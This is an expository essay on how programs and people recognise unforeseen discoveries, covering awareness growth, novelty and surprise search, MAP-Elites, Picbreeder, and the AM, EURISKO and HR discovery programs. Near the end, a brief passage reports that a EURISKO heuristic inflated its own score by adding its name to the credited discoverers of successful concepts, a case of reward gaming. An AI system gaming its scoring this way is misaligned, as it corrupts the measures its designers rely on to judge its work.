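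The inspector's suspicion was still reasonable, because both of her hypotheses made the evidence improbable. Wenmackers and Romeijn regard this as the typical reason for introducing a new hypothesis, though their model does not cover the decision to do so. A low likelihood alone does not justify a new hypothesis. Any exact sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, but it does not require a new theory. Five positive tests stand out because a careless kitchen would produce one on average. A program can also compare expected and observed results in this way, and so detect that its list of hypotheses is probably incomplete before it can identify what is missing.

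An agent can recognise a valuable finding it did not anticipate only if it records enough data. Savage warned against "losing serendipity" by working with too rigid a model, and gave the example of measuring the melting point of californium. Looking for a melting point presupposes that californium melts, but it might turn straight into vapour or soften gradually like glass. A program that stored only one temperature per sample could not detect either possibility.

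### How much goes unconceived

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that the history of science gives us reason to take seriously the possibility that the truth is something nobody has conceived. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory because they have ruled out the rivals they can think of. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* summarises his argument as saying that scientists in some fields have repeatedly failed to conceive of relevant alternatives, so scientists today are probably failing too. Muntean (2025) points out that this is a claim about what scientists can conceive, not about the theories. It should therefore apply to any searcher with a limited ability to generate hypotheses, including a program.

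The main reply is that past failures need not carry over to the present. Dellsén's *Realism and the absence of rivals* analyses when absence of evidence is evidence of absence, and argues that the likelihood of unseen rivals depends on social and historical factors such as how scientific communities are organised. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a good rival theory exists. If scientists would find an existing rival 90 percent of the time, not finding one lowers that chance to about 9 percent. If they would find it only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 47 percent.

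This reply defeats a simple extrapolation from the past, but it does not show that today's scientists are in the 90 percent case. Nobody has measured how often a community would find a radically new theory if one existed. For automated search, the detection rate also depends on how varied the attempts are. A thousand runs of a program add little if they all draw hypotheses from the same narrow range. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* raises a separate objection to Stanford's argument, that it is unclear which missed theories count as relevant and therefore how many failures the historical record contains.

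### Adding a possibility to the list

Economists and philosophers call it awareness growth when an agent begins to consider a possibility it had left out. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate two kinds with a tenant who is thinking of buying a flat and has considered only whether her rent will go up. If she realises that her landlord might sell, she adds a possibility incompatible with the old ones (expansion). If she realises that interest rates might change, she splits old possibilities into finer ones (refinement).

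The best-known rule for revising beliefs in such cases comes from *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013), which builds the list of possible states of the world from actions and consequences. If a laboratory has two glue recipes and each can either hold or break, there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence, such as a bond that peels off cleanly, raises the number to 3 × 3 = 9. Discovering a third recipe instead raises it to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, because each old state splits in two. Karni and Vierø mention Columbus as an example of discovering a new consequence. He could allow for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for reaching a continent he had never heard of.

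Under their rule, a new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. Suppose a joint made with a trusted recipe fails at half its usual load. The laboratory gives a probability of 0.2 to damp air and 0.8 to a bad batch of hardener. A technician then suggests a loose screw in the gauge, and everyone agrees to give that 0.1. The old explanations have to share the remaining 0.9:

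- damp air: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- bad hardener: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- loose screw: 0.10

Damp air is still a quarter as probable as bad hardener. Adding the screw as a possible cause was an ordinary Bayesian update in reverse. If somebody checks the screw and finds it tight, updating removes the 0.1 and divides the other two probabilities by 0.9, which brings back 0.2 and 0.8.

The rule does not determine the 0.1. Karni and Vierø accept this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't help a search much, because whether anyone checks the gauge depends on the probability of the new explanation. The rule also applies only once the technician has thought of the screw.

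### When the old ratios should change

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility can rightly change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose your partner says she has to work late, and you then see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they are planning your surprise party, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to their being just good friends, because planning a party would explain the visit without an affair.

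A defender of the rule can split this change into two steps. First the party is added to the list with the old ratios intact, and then ordinary learning changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a model of this kind, in which an agent can obey the rule and still end up with different ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that there is often nothing to cause the second step. This objection is debatable in the party example, because the friend's suggestion may itself be evidence.

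Their objection is stronger in another case. A customer wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. She becomes more confident that the film is a thriller without having observed anything new.

*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) presents a more damaging pair of cases. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge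 instead. If you give the new possibility a probability of 0.2 in each case, the sensible revisions are as follows.

| Case | Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Singer | Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Singer | Another tenant | not considered | 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin | Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Coin | Tails with Stonehenge | not considered | 0.2 |

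In the flat, the landlord and Bob remain equally likely, and the probability that the singer is a tenant rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With the coin, heads and tails remain equally likely, and only the lion becomes less likely. The two cases have the same logical form and the same starting numbers, so a program could not work out from these which ratio to preserve. It would also need the information that an engraving does not affect how a fair coin lands. Nor could it preserve every old ratio, because "Bob" and "a tenant" both started at 0.5 and would have to stay equal, which would leave no probability for a second tenant.

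Mahtani's explanation is that you already had an attitude to the new possibility before you consciously considered it. A first-time visitor to what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised to meet a second tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. The explanation is plausible for the tenant and coin cases, and it resembles the unwritten standards of the previous section. But Mahtani does not try to extend it to radically new concepts, where a searcher most needs help. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from the same cases. He distinguishes revising the set of possibilities from extending beliefs over the new set, and argues that philosophers need a theory of the first before they can state a rule for the second.

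Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines which beliefs an agent should hold fixed. They still allow the agent to keep the old ratios when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare. In the gauge example, thinking of a loose screw gives no reason to favour damp air over bad hardener, so 0.18 and 0.72 are reasonable. But someone has to judge that the screw is irrelevant to that comparison, which depends on knowing about glue and gauges.

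### Choosing when the worth of an outcome is unknown

An agent can also think of an outcome without knowing what it would be worth. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people cannot know what some experiences are like until they have had them, and that some of these experiences also change what a person cares about. Having a first child is the best-known example. If the value of parenthood to you depends on what it will be like for you, you cannot assign it a value before deciding. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover the new life and the preferences that come with it.

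Critics reply that not knowing what something is like is one more kind of uncertainty. Someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, might expect a 40 percent chance of enjoyment worth 10 and a 60 percent chance of disgust worth −5. The average is 1, so it is worth a try. Steele and Stefánsson similarly argue that people can compare a film festival with an evening at home, even though part of the festival's appeal is the chance to see genres they have never heard of.

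This reply works well when the numbers can come from other people's experience, as they can for durian, but it is weaker for a finding that is new to everybody. It also does not settle which preferences to use if the experience changes them. 3M would have valued Spencer Silver's weak adhesive differently in 1968 and in 1980, and averaging over uncertain outcomes does not determine which valuation a search in 1968 should have used.

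Steele and Stefánsson extend their approach to outcomes that the agent cannot describe. They object to the usual catch-all because nobody can conceive of every other way the world might be, so theirs covers only what the agent suspects she has left out. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker may prefer the plan under every outcome she can list and still reject it because of outcomes she cannot list. Suppose the listed outcomes have a total probability of 0.95 and an average value of 10, while the unlisted ones have a total probability of 0.05 and an average value of −300. The expected value is 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, so she should reject the plan.

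The example shows that she can be cautious about the unknown and still maximise expected value, but it gives her no way to find the −300. In the method that Steele and Stefánsson describe, an observer infers her attitude to the unlisted outcomes from her choice, so the inferred attitude cannot guide that choice.

Past experience gives some guidance about how often to expect surprises. Steele and Stefánsson recommend that an agent expect more surprises in situations as novel or complex as those that have surprised it before. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) treats a simpler version mathematically, in which an agent samples objects and has beliefs about whether the next will be of a kind it has never met. An insect collector who found five new species in the last hundred catches can reasonably expect to find more, but that record does not show how valuable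 new finds are.

### Whether to keep an odd result

A searcher that cannot value a strange result today can still keep it. Suppose storing the result costs 2 and there is a 0.001 chance that somebody will later find a use for it worth 5,000. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 5,000 = 5, so storing it gains 3 on average. A laboratory that stored ten thousand such results would spend 20,000 and could expect about ten uses, worth 50,000 in total.

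The 0.001 is the weak point in this calculation. Storage breaks even at a probability of 2 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0004. If the true figure is 0.0001, the ten thousand recipes will yield one use on average and the laboratory will lose 15,000. Few people could tell by intuition whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. The laboratory can't work it out from the use itself either, because the 0.001 is the probability of a catch-all, which covers uses nobody has thought of. The 5,000 is also a guess.

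One possible base rate comes from "sleeping beauties", scientific papers that attract few citations for years and many later. According to *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*, Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield found that about 1.3 papers in every 10,000 fit this pattern. If we use that figure as the probability, the expected benefit of storage falls to 0.65, well below its cost of 2.

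That result should not decide the matter. The count depends on where the researchers set their thresholds, and *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports a continuous range from mild to extreme cases. Published papers have passed review and are easy to find, so their rate may be too high an estimate for rejected glue recipes. It could also be too low, since a recipe can be useful without becoming famous.

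Late recognition suggests that early attention is a poor test of value, especially for unusual work. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) sorted 87,475 papers from 1970 into ten groups by novelty. After the first decade, the most novel papers were still getting new and larger bursts of citations, while the least novel had no delayed burst. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a similar finding, that novel papers may do no better than others in the short term but are more likely to be highly cited in the long term. *Forsaking your own* (2025) reports that Garfield's papers on delayed recognition were also recognised late.

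Such papers are also hard to identify in advance. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) points out that no citation model of the time could predict them, because in every model a paper gathered citations early or never gathered many. A search that deleted whatever attracted no early interest would make the same assumption.

Some neglected papers, however, could have been understood by their first readers. *Delayed Recognition* lists causes of neglect including an excess of things to read, poor writing and the author's low standing, as well as conflict with existing theory. The biologist Gunther Stent described a narrower category, the premature discovery, which no simple series of logical steps can connect to accepted knowledge. The usual example is Mendel's work on inheritance, published in 1866 and largely ignored until 1900. Citation counts alone cannot distinguish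 a premature discovery from a good paper that nobody happened to read.

Recognition also depends on who is looking. Scientists tend to be slow to cite novel papers, but *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that, among papers cited by patents, novel ones receive their first patent citation sooner than the others. It suggests that this may be because novel papers cover less popular topics and so face less competition for attention.

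A laboratory can also raise the 0.001, which is the chance that a use exists multiplied by the chance that someone who needs it will find the record. If these are 0.01 and 0.1, a better index that raises the second to 0.5 increases the expected benefit from 5 to 25. The laboratory can also cut the cost by keeping the recipe and its measurements but not the glue. If that costs 0.02, storage breaks even at a probability of four in a million, so the exact probability hardly matters.

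Physical samples and follow-up experiments are still expensive, so the laboratory has to choose among them. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that a rarely cited paper's chance of recognition falls rapidly the longer it is neglected. If the same is true of glues, it would make sense to discard old samples after a few years and keep their records indefinitely.

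## Searching for novelty without an objective

A search can store a strange result in case someone later finds a use for it. It can also build its next candidates on that result, even if the result scored badly. In 2008 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed an extreme version called novelty search, which ignores the goal and builds on whatever differs most from what it has already tried.

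Novelty search is a form of evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidates, picks some as parents, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. The program normally picks parents with an objective function, a formula that scores candidates higher the closer they are to the goal, such as the glue search's rule that more force is better.

### How an objective can mislead

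In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) make the full case against relying on such a formula. Their argument can be set out in six steps.

1. An objective function rewards candidates for being close to the goal.
2. The candidates that lead to the goal may be far from it by that measure.
3. A search that keeps only high scorers will then discard candidates it needs.
4. For an ambitious goal, nobody knows the right intermediate candidates, so nobody can write a formula that rewards them.
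5. A candidate that opens a new route usually does something earlier candidates did not do.
6. So a search that rewards difference may keep what the objective would discard.

An objective is called deceptive when it steers a search away from its own goal. The Chinese finger trap is an example. It is a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so to get free you have to push them together first, which looks like the opposite of progress. An intermediate candidate that leads to a success it does not resemble is called a stepping stone.

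*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* does not simply recommend a better scoring formula, because it argues that the more ambitious the objective, the less its score helps in choosing which way to go. It also points out that natural evolution, technology and art have produced great things without a single final goal. These examples are only indirect support, since nobody can rerun the history of life with a goal added.

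The inference from step 5 to step 6 is doubtful because most new things lead nowhere, so a search for novelty might wander forever. Lehman and Stanley reply that there are far fewer behaviours than programs, because many different programs do the same thing. The search also runs out of simple behaviours. A two-legged robot rewarded for moving in new ways will begin by falling over in every direction. Once it has tried every way of falling, it can do something new only by staying upright for a while.

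### How novelty search works

The program first needs a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the position where the robot stopped. Two robots that stop in the same position count as identical, even if they took different routes.

The archive stores only those past candidates whose descriptors were very different from the rest when they appeared. The novelty score of a new candidate is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

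novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) ÷ k

Suppose *k* is 2 and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0), measured in metres. Two new robots now stop at different places:

- Robot A stops at (0, 1). Its nearest neighbours are 1 and 2 metres away, so it scores 1.5.
- Robot B stops at (4, 3). Its nearest neighbours are 3 and 4 metres away, so it scores 3.5.

If the goal is a metre from A but on the other side of a wall, an objective based on straight-line distance would score A higher than B. Novelty search instead selects B and makes more robots like it. B also enters the archive if the threshold is 3. A later robot that stops in the same place as B would have neighbours at 0 and 3 metres and score only 1.5, so the search would favour robots that stop elsewhere.

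The score contains no information about the goal, but the program still has one written test of success, which checks every robot against the goal to determine when to stop.

### The early experiments

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still the standard evidence for the argument. A small neural network steered each simulated robot, using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks the same way each time and changed only the rule for choosing parents.

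In a medium maze, novelty search and objective-based search each succeeded in all 40 runs. Novelty search tried about 18,000 robots on average before succeeding, and objective-based search about 56,000. In the hard maze, where a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Objective-based search succeeded in 3, no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4.

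The objective was arguably a poor one, because it measured straight-line distance and ignored the walls. Measuring distance along the corridors would probably have led the robots to the goal. Lehman and Stanley could answer that only someone who knows the route can write that measure. This is a good answer for problems where nobody knows the route, but the hard maze is not evidence of how common such problems are, because its designers built it to be deceptive.

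The walking experiment is less open to this criticism, because distance walked is a standard objective for two-legged robots. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.0 metres in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for those from objective-based search. The single best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from objective-based search covered 6.8 metres. Lehman and Stanley still warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply "better".

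### Surprise search

A behaviour can be new without being surprising, as when a random glue recipe makes sludge. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) built a search on this distinction in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*. It rewards robots for going far from where the program predicts they will go, whereas novelty search rewards them for going far from where robots have already been. Their earlier paper, *Surprise Search* (2016), compared novelty to position and surprise to velocity.

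The program sorts the robots' final positions into clusters and tracks the centre of each cluster over the last two generations. It then extends the line between the two centres by one step. If a centre moved from (2, 0) to (4, 0), the program predicts (6, 0). If this were the only prediction, a robot that stopped at (6, 0) would score 0, even if no robot had been there before, while one that went back to (2, 0) would score 4.

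Gravina and colleagues tested the method on the older mazes and on two harder ones, with 100 runs each. They also tried a version that measured distance from the current clusters and made no prediction. These are the numbers of solved runs in the harder mazes:

| Maze | Objective | Novelty search | Surprise search | Surprise search without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0 | 85 | 99 | 88 |
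| Extremely hard | 0 | 48 | 67 | 39 |

The last column suggests that the predictions themselves help, but some of the gap could come from tuning, because Gravina and colleagues chose the settings separately for each maze, from 6 options for novelty search and about 24 for surprise search. They then kept the settings fixed and ran both methods on 60 newly generated mazes. Surprise search succeeded in more runs than novelty search in 40 percent of these mazes and in fewer in 8 percent, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

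They say they lack evidence about why surprise search does better. Reviewers of an earlier paper suggested that it might be because surprise search can return to places it has already visited, which novelty search penalises. A later robot may reach the same spot with a larger network and be able to continue from there.

This is a narrow kind of surprise. The program predicts only that its population will keep drifting in the same direction, so people may learn nothing unexpected about mazes from a robot that departs from this prediction.

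### Keeping quality in view

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest fine-tuning its best results with an ordinary objective. They also report Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with the objective found more exact ones.

Another option is a minimal criterion, a requirement that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley took the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce. Gravina and colleagues mention a version of surprise search that designed game weapons and required each one to be balanced and effective.

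In the glue search, a minimal criterion could be that the glue must hold up a sheet of paper. This would remove sludge that doesn't stick and keep Spencer Silver's weak adhesive. A criterion strict enough for aeroplanes would remove Silver's adhesive too. Whoever sets the criterion therefore needs some idea of how weak a useful glue could be, but doesn't need to know what it would be used for.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, makes candidates compete only with others of their own kind. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, describe the procedure:

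1. The designers choose a few measures of behaviour and divide their ranges into a grid of cells.
2. The program tests a candidate and finds its cell.
3. If the cell is empty, the candidate goes in. If it is occupied, the better performer stays.
4. The program picks some of the stored candidates, alters them and returns to step 2.

For glue, the measures might be curing time and the residue left after peeling. Dividing each into ten bands would give 100 cells, and each cell would keep its strongest recipe. A glue that holds 300 newtons and ruins the surface could not displace one that holds 5 newtons and peels off cleanly, because they would be in different cells. Silver's recipe would have a good chance of surviving in such a search.

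MAP-Elites is one of the quality-diversity methods, which aim to return a varied collection of good candidates. A laboratory that wants only an aircraft glue may have no use for the candidates in the other 99 cells, but someone looking for a bookmark adhesive could find one there.

### Picbreeder and the car

Some of the ideas behind novelty search came from Picbreeder, a website that opened to the public in August 2007 and let people select which images to breed. Users saw 15 images, clicked on the ones they liked and received 15 altered descendants, repeating this until they had something worth publishing (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). Anyone else could then start from the published image, a process called branching.

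A small network of mathematical functions drew each image by computing the colour of every point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Mutations gradually added functions and connections, so images could become more complex. Random networks produced images with some structure but nothing recognisable. Users reached faces, animals, landscapes and planets by selecting and branching.

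By August 2010, users had published more than 7,500 images, 88 percent of which branched from an earlier one. The average image took about 151 generations to evolve, while a single session lasted about 20. One user published over 2,500 images, so fewer people contributed than one might assume from the total.

Stanley bred a picture of a car on Picbreeder without intending to. He started with an alien face that another user had evolved. As he tells it in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, he was breeding it to get more alien faces when its eyes moved down and turned into wheels. He followed the change and ended up with a sports car, according to Quanta Magazine (2019). If he had been looking for a car, he would not have selected the alien face, because it doesn't look like one.

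Stanley's own story does not quite support his conclusion that you can find things only by not looking for them. Once he had noticed the wheels, he apparently had a car in mind, and selecting for one worked. Searching without an objective was useful until the population was close to something like a car, at which point having an objective became useful.

The ratings on Picbreeder offer broader evidence about stepping stones. A top-rated image had 0.37 top-rated children on average, against 0.09 for images in general, so popularity was some guide to which images were worth breeding from. But Secretan and colleagues found that most top-rated images did not have top-rated parents. Some of those parents were probably overlooked, since an image needed three ratings to count as top-rated and the average image had 1.4. A site that kept only its top-rated images would still have lost the parents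 of most of its later successes.

### Trying to find the same images again

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether an automated search could reach Picbreeder images when given them as targets. They used the site's own evolutionary program on six published images, scoring each candidate by comparing it with the target point by point. The program had a population of 150, compared with the 15 images users had seen at a time, and ran 20 times per target for up to 30,000 generations each.

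| Target | Generations when users found it | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The program could draw the Skull, because it had already done so. Woolley and Stanley blame the objective for the failure to reproduce it. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a formula that rewards resemblance to a skull gives them low scores. The successful runs built up their images piece by piece, which made their networks larger than necessary. The networks for the simple pattern had about 23 connections, compared with 5 in the original.

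The test is weaker evidence against objectives than it seems, because the automated runs had a much harder task than the users did. The runs had to reproduce one particular image, the Skull, while the users only had to reach some striking image. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that a person starting from scratch would find the Skull virtually impossible to evolve again. They argue, reasonably, that the achievement to explain is the steady supply of interesting images.

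The experiment shows that point-by-point resemblance was a poor guide, even to a pattern that users had reached in five generations. Woolley and Stanley go further and claim that a better way of comparing images would not help, because an image's early ancestors look nothing like it. They support this with the ancestry of the Eye but did not test other comparisons.

### The specification hidden in the descriptor

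Novelty search has no written objective, but a person still has to write the behaviour descriptor. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure of novelty, like an objective function, "must be fitted to the domain". For the maze, they chose the robot's final position because where the robot ends up matters there, not how it moves. They knew that the task was to get somewhere, so their descriptor contains part of the answer.

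They also tested a worse descriptor, the robot's distance from the goal. Robots on opposite sides of the maze could then count as identical, and novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Boldi and colleagues make the same complaint about MAP-Elites, because choosing its measures often requires prior knowledge.

One reply is that the choice of descriptor need not be precise. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position at 200 moments, a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search did about as well as before. When they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and recorded only the square where the robot stopped, the search took about three times as long but still worked far better than objective-based search. All these descriptors used positions, though, so the results show only that the level of detail mattered little once somebody had picked the right quantity.

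The other reply is that a designer needs to know less to name a quantity than to name a target. The designer has to know that position matters, but not which positions lead to the goal. This is correct, and it is the advantage of novelty search over an objective, but the designer still has to know which differences are worth recording.

In the glue search, what the archive keeps depends on the descriptor. If the descriptor is pulling force alone, Silver's adhesive and a useless sludge that holds the same weight count as the same behaviour, and the archive keeps whichever came first. If the descriptor also includes the residue left after peeling, the two are far apart and the search keeps both. But somebody has to think of measuring residue, and a laboratory trying to glue aeroplanes together has no obvious reason to do so.

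A longer list of measurements makes such an omission less likely, but it also creates more ways for worthless candidates to count as new. Lehman and Stanley mention a universal measure of difference, based on information theory, that would save designers from choosing what to measure. But it would treat all differences alike, including those nobody cares about.

### Large spaces and rival methods

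Novelty search also weakens when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could leave it for an empty plain. Each robot that stopped at a new spot on the plain counted as novel without having learned anything about mazes. With the walls removed, novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2, so switching to an objective did not help.

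One response is to let a person choose among the novel candidates. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes a system in which a user selects promising behaviours from a set. The user can then ask for ordinary offspring, a short burst of novelty search or a burst of optimisation. In the medium and hard mazes, the system was three to four times faster than novelty search alone, and eight to ten times faster in wall-clock time, including the user's time.

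These mazes still had their outer walls, so the experiment does not test whether human guidance solves the problem of large spaces. A person watching the robots can presumably also see where the goal is, which would not be true of an open scientific question. The result suggests that a few human choices can replace a lot of undirected exploration. But relying on human guidance brings back an evaluator with a sense of what is promising, which novelty search had seemed to make unnecessary.

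Boldi and colleagues pose a different challenge by keeping the objective but splitting its single score into many. They choose parents by lexicase selection. The program puts the partial scores in random order, keeps the candidates that do best on the first, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on. It uses a new random order to choose each parent.

One of their tasks is the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. A tour of 63 squares may be useless as a starting point for a full one, so the objective is deceptive. Suppose the program scores each quarter of the board separately. One tour covers 12, 12, 12 and 4 squares, and another covers 3, 3, 3 and 16. The first has the higher total, 40 to 25, but lexicase selection picks the second whenever it considers the last quarter first, so both tours can have offspring.

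With 16 or 64 partial scores, this method found longer tours than MAP-Elites and did better in a deceptive maze. MAP-Elites generally explored more widely when the task was to cover the maze and nothing misled the search. The comparison did not include novelty search, but it undermines the claim that a search must abandon its objective to escape deception.

It is less successful at avoiding hidden specifications. In the maze, Boldi and colleagues split the score by the robot's position, the same quantity Lehman and Stanley used in their descriptor. In both cases, the designers had to know that position mattered.

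Research on novelty search continues, usually in combination with some measure of performance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, run it on several related tasks at once. Their program pushes the separate searches into different regions and passes useful candidates between them. On mazes, simulated robot control and a generative task, it covered more behaviours than the methods they compared it with. They also describe a version that adds performance to the score:

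score = w × performance + (1 − w) × novelty

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. According to Liu and colleagues, a practical reason for including performance is that candidates with the same descriptor can differ greatly in how well they do the task.

### Which grade of recognition this achieves

Novelty search in a maze achieves the first grade of recognition, the new instance. Nobody could have written down the network that solved the hard maze, but somebody had written the test for success in advance: the robot had to stop within five units of the goal. The novelty score did not mark the solution as a success. Without that test, the program would have recorded one more unusual position and carried on.

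The scoring rule stays the same as the archive grows, although the same behaviour can score 3.5 on its first appearance and 1.5 later because the archive has changed. Adding entries can bring a candidate's nearest neighbours closer but can never move them further away. A copy of the evaluator saved early in the search, with its smaller archive, would therefore score a late finding at least as high as the current evaluator does, so no finding needs a changed standard to enter the archive.

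The score also cannot measure value, because value depends on circumstances outside the search. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, give the example of a bicycle with gears, which is an innovation only if there are hills and people want to climb them. A search that compared bicycles only with earlier bicycles could detect that the gears were different, but not whether they were valuable.

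Picbreeder's users reached the second grade, the unwritten standard, because they could recognise an appealing picture but nobody could have written a formula for one. Researchers have since rebuilt the site with AI models choosing the images. Stanley set out to breed aliens and ended up with a car, but this changed his aim and not his standard, since he would surely have recognised a car on the day he started. Novelty search might also have kept the alien with the low eyes, but only if its descriptor recorded where the eyes were.

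## Hand-written measures of interest: heuristics, learning progress and surprise

Novelty search counts every difference in its descriptor equally, so it cannot separate an interesting difference from a dull one. Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to write down what makes a result interesting, so that a program can rank its findings. The early attempts were long lists of rules for mathematics. Later ones use a single quantity, such as how much the program has learned or how much a result changes the program's beliefs.

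### AM, EURISKO and HR

Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, or AM, for his 1976 Stanford doctorate. AM started with roughly 115 elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or altering its definition. Others scored the concepts and tasks, and AM always did the highest-scoring task next.

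The scoring rules concerned a concept's form, not its subject. A concept gained points if it had some examples but not too many, or if two different routes led to it. Under another rule, AM examined the extreme cases of any interesting function. Once AM had a function that listed a number's divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. The rule also led it to numbers with unusually many divisors, which Ramanujan had studied decades earlier. AM arrived at Goldbach's conjecture too, though it only noticed patterns in examples and proved nothing. No rule mentioned primes, so they were a new instance, an unforeseen candidate that passed a test Lenat had written.

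*Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011), which uses a later program, credits Lenat with showing that heuristics for mathematical discovery can be formalised, but also mentions criticism of his methods. The best-known critics, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, argued in 1984 that Lenat's descriptions did not match the program closely enough for anyone to tell what its general rules had achieved. Some steps seemed to rely on rules written specifically for them.

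Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation of AM's success in the same year. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts by small edits. Lisp is close enough to elementary mathematics that a small edit often gives another meaningful concept. For example, setting the two inputs of multiplication equal gives squaring. AM was therefore searching a space full of good candidates, and it did worse as it moved away from its starting concepts.

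AM's results also depended on its user. Lenat could name a concept and steer AM towards it, and only someone who already knows about primes would see why a list that begins 2, 3, 5, 7 matters. Separating the value of AM's ratings from the reader's judgement would require a blind test, in which a mathematician assesses the concepts AM rated highest mixed with randomly edited ones.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, also searched for new heuristics. Each heuristic had a score that rose when it led to something valuable. EURISKO helped Lenat win a national tournament in designing fleets for a war game in 1981 and 1982, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent. One heuristic reached almost the maximum score. Lenat found that it looked for concepts that had just scored well and added its own name to the list of their discoverers, an early case of Goodhart's law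 in automated search.

In 1996, Simon Colton began work on HR, a program named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. HR made small changes to existing concepts, proposed statements that linked them, and tried to prove or disprove the statements. It scored each concept by a weighted sum of measures, such as how many objects it applied to and how complicated its definition was. According to *Adventures in Mathematical Reasoning* (2020), one of Colton's supervisors told him to avoid number theory because people had studied it for thousands of years. Colton ignored the advice, and HR made several discoveries in number theory.

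One such concept was the refactorable number, which is a number divisible by how many divisors it has. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton later learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990, so the concept was new only relative to HR's record.

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, notes that most current systems rely on one hand-picked measure, and that each of these measures has obvious counterexamples when used alone. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a program that searches for the measure itself. But somebody still has to choose how to judge the measures, and according to Gangloff this program judges them only by the concepts they help produce.

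### Prediction error and the noise problem

A list of rules about divisors and definitions is no help in a glue laboratory. A more general idea is to reward a program whenever its predictions fail, since a failed prediction means there is something it does not understand. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, trace this idea to early work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is one of their co-authors. The agent keeps a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of the error:

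reward = (outcome − prediction)²

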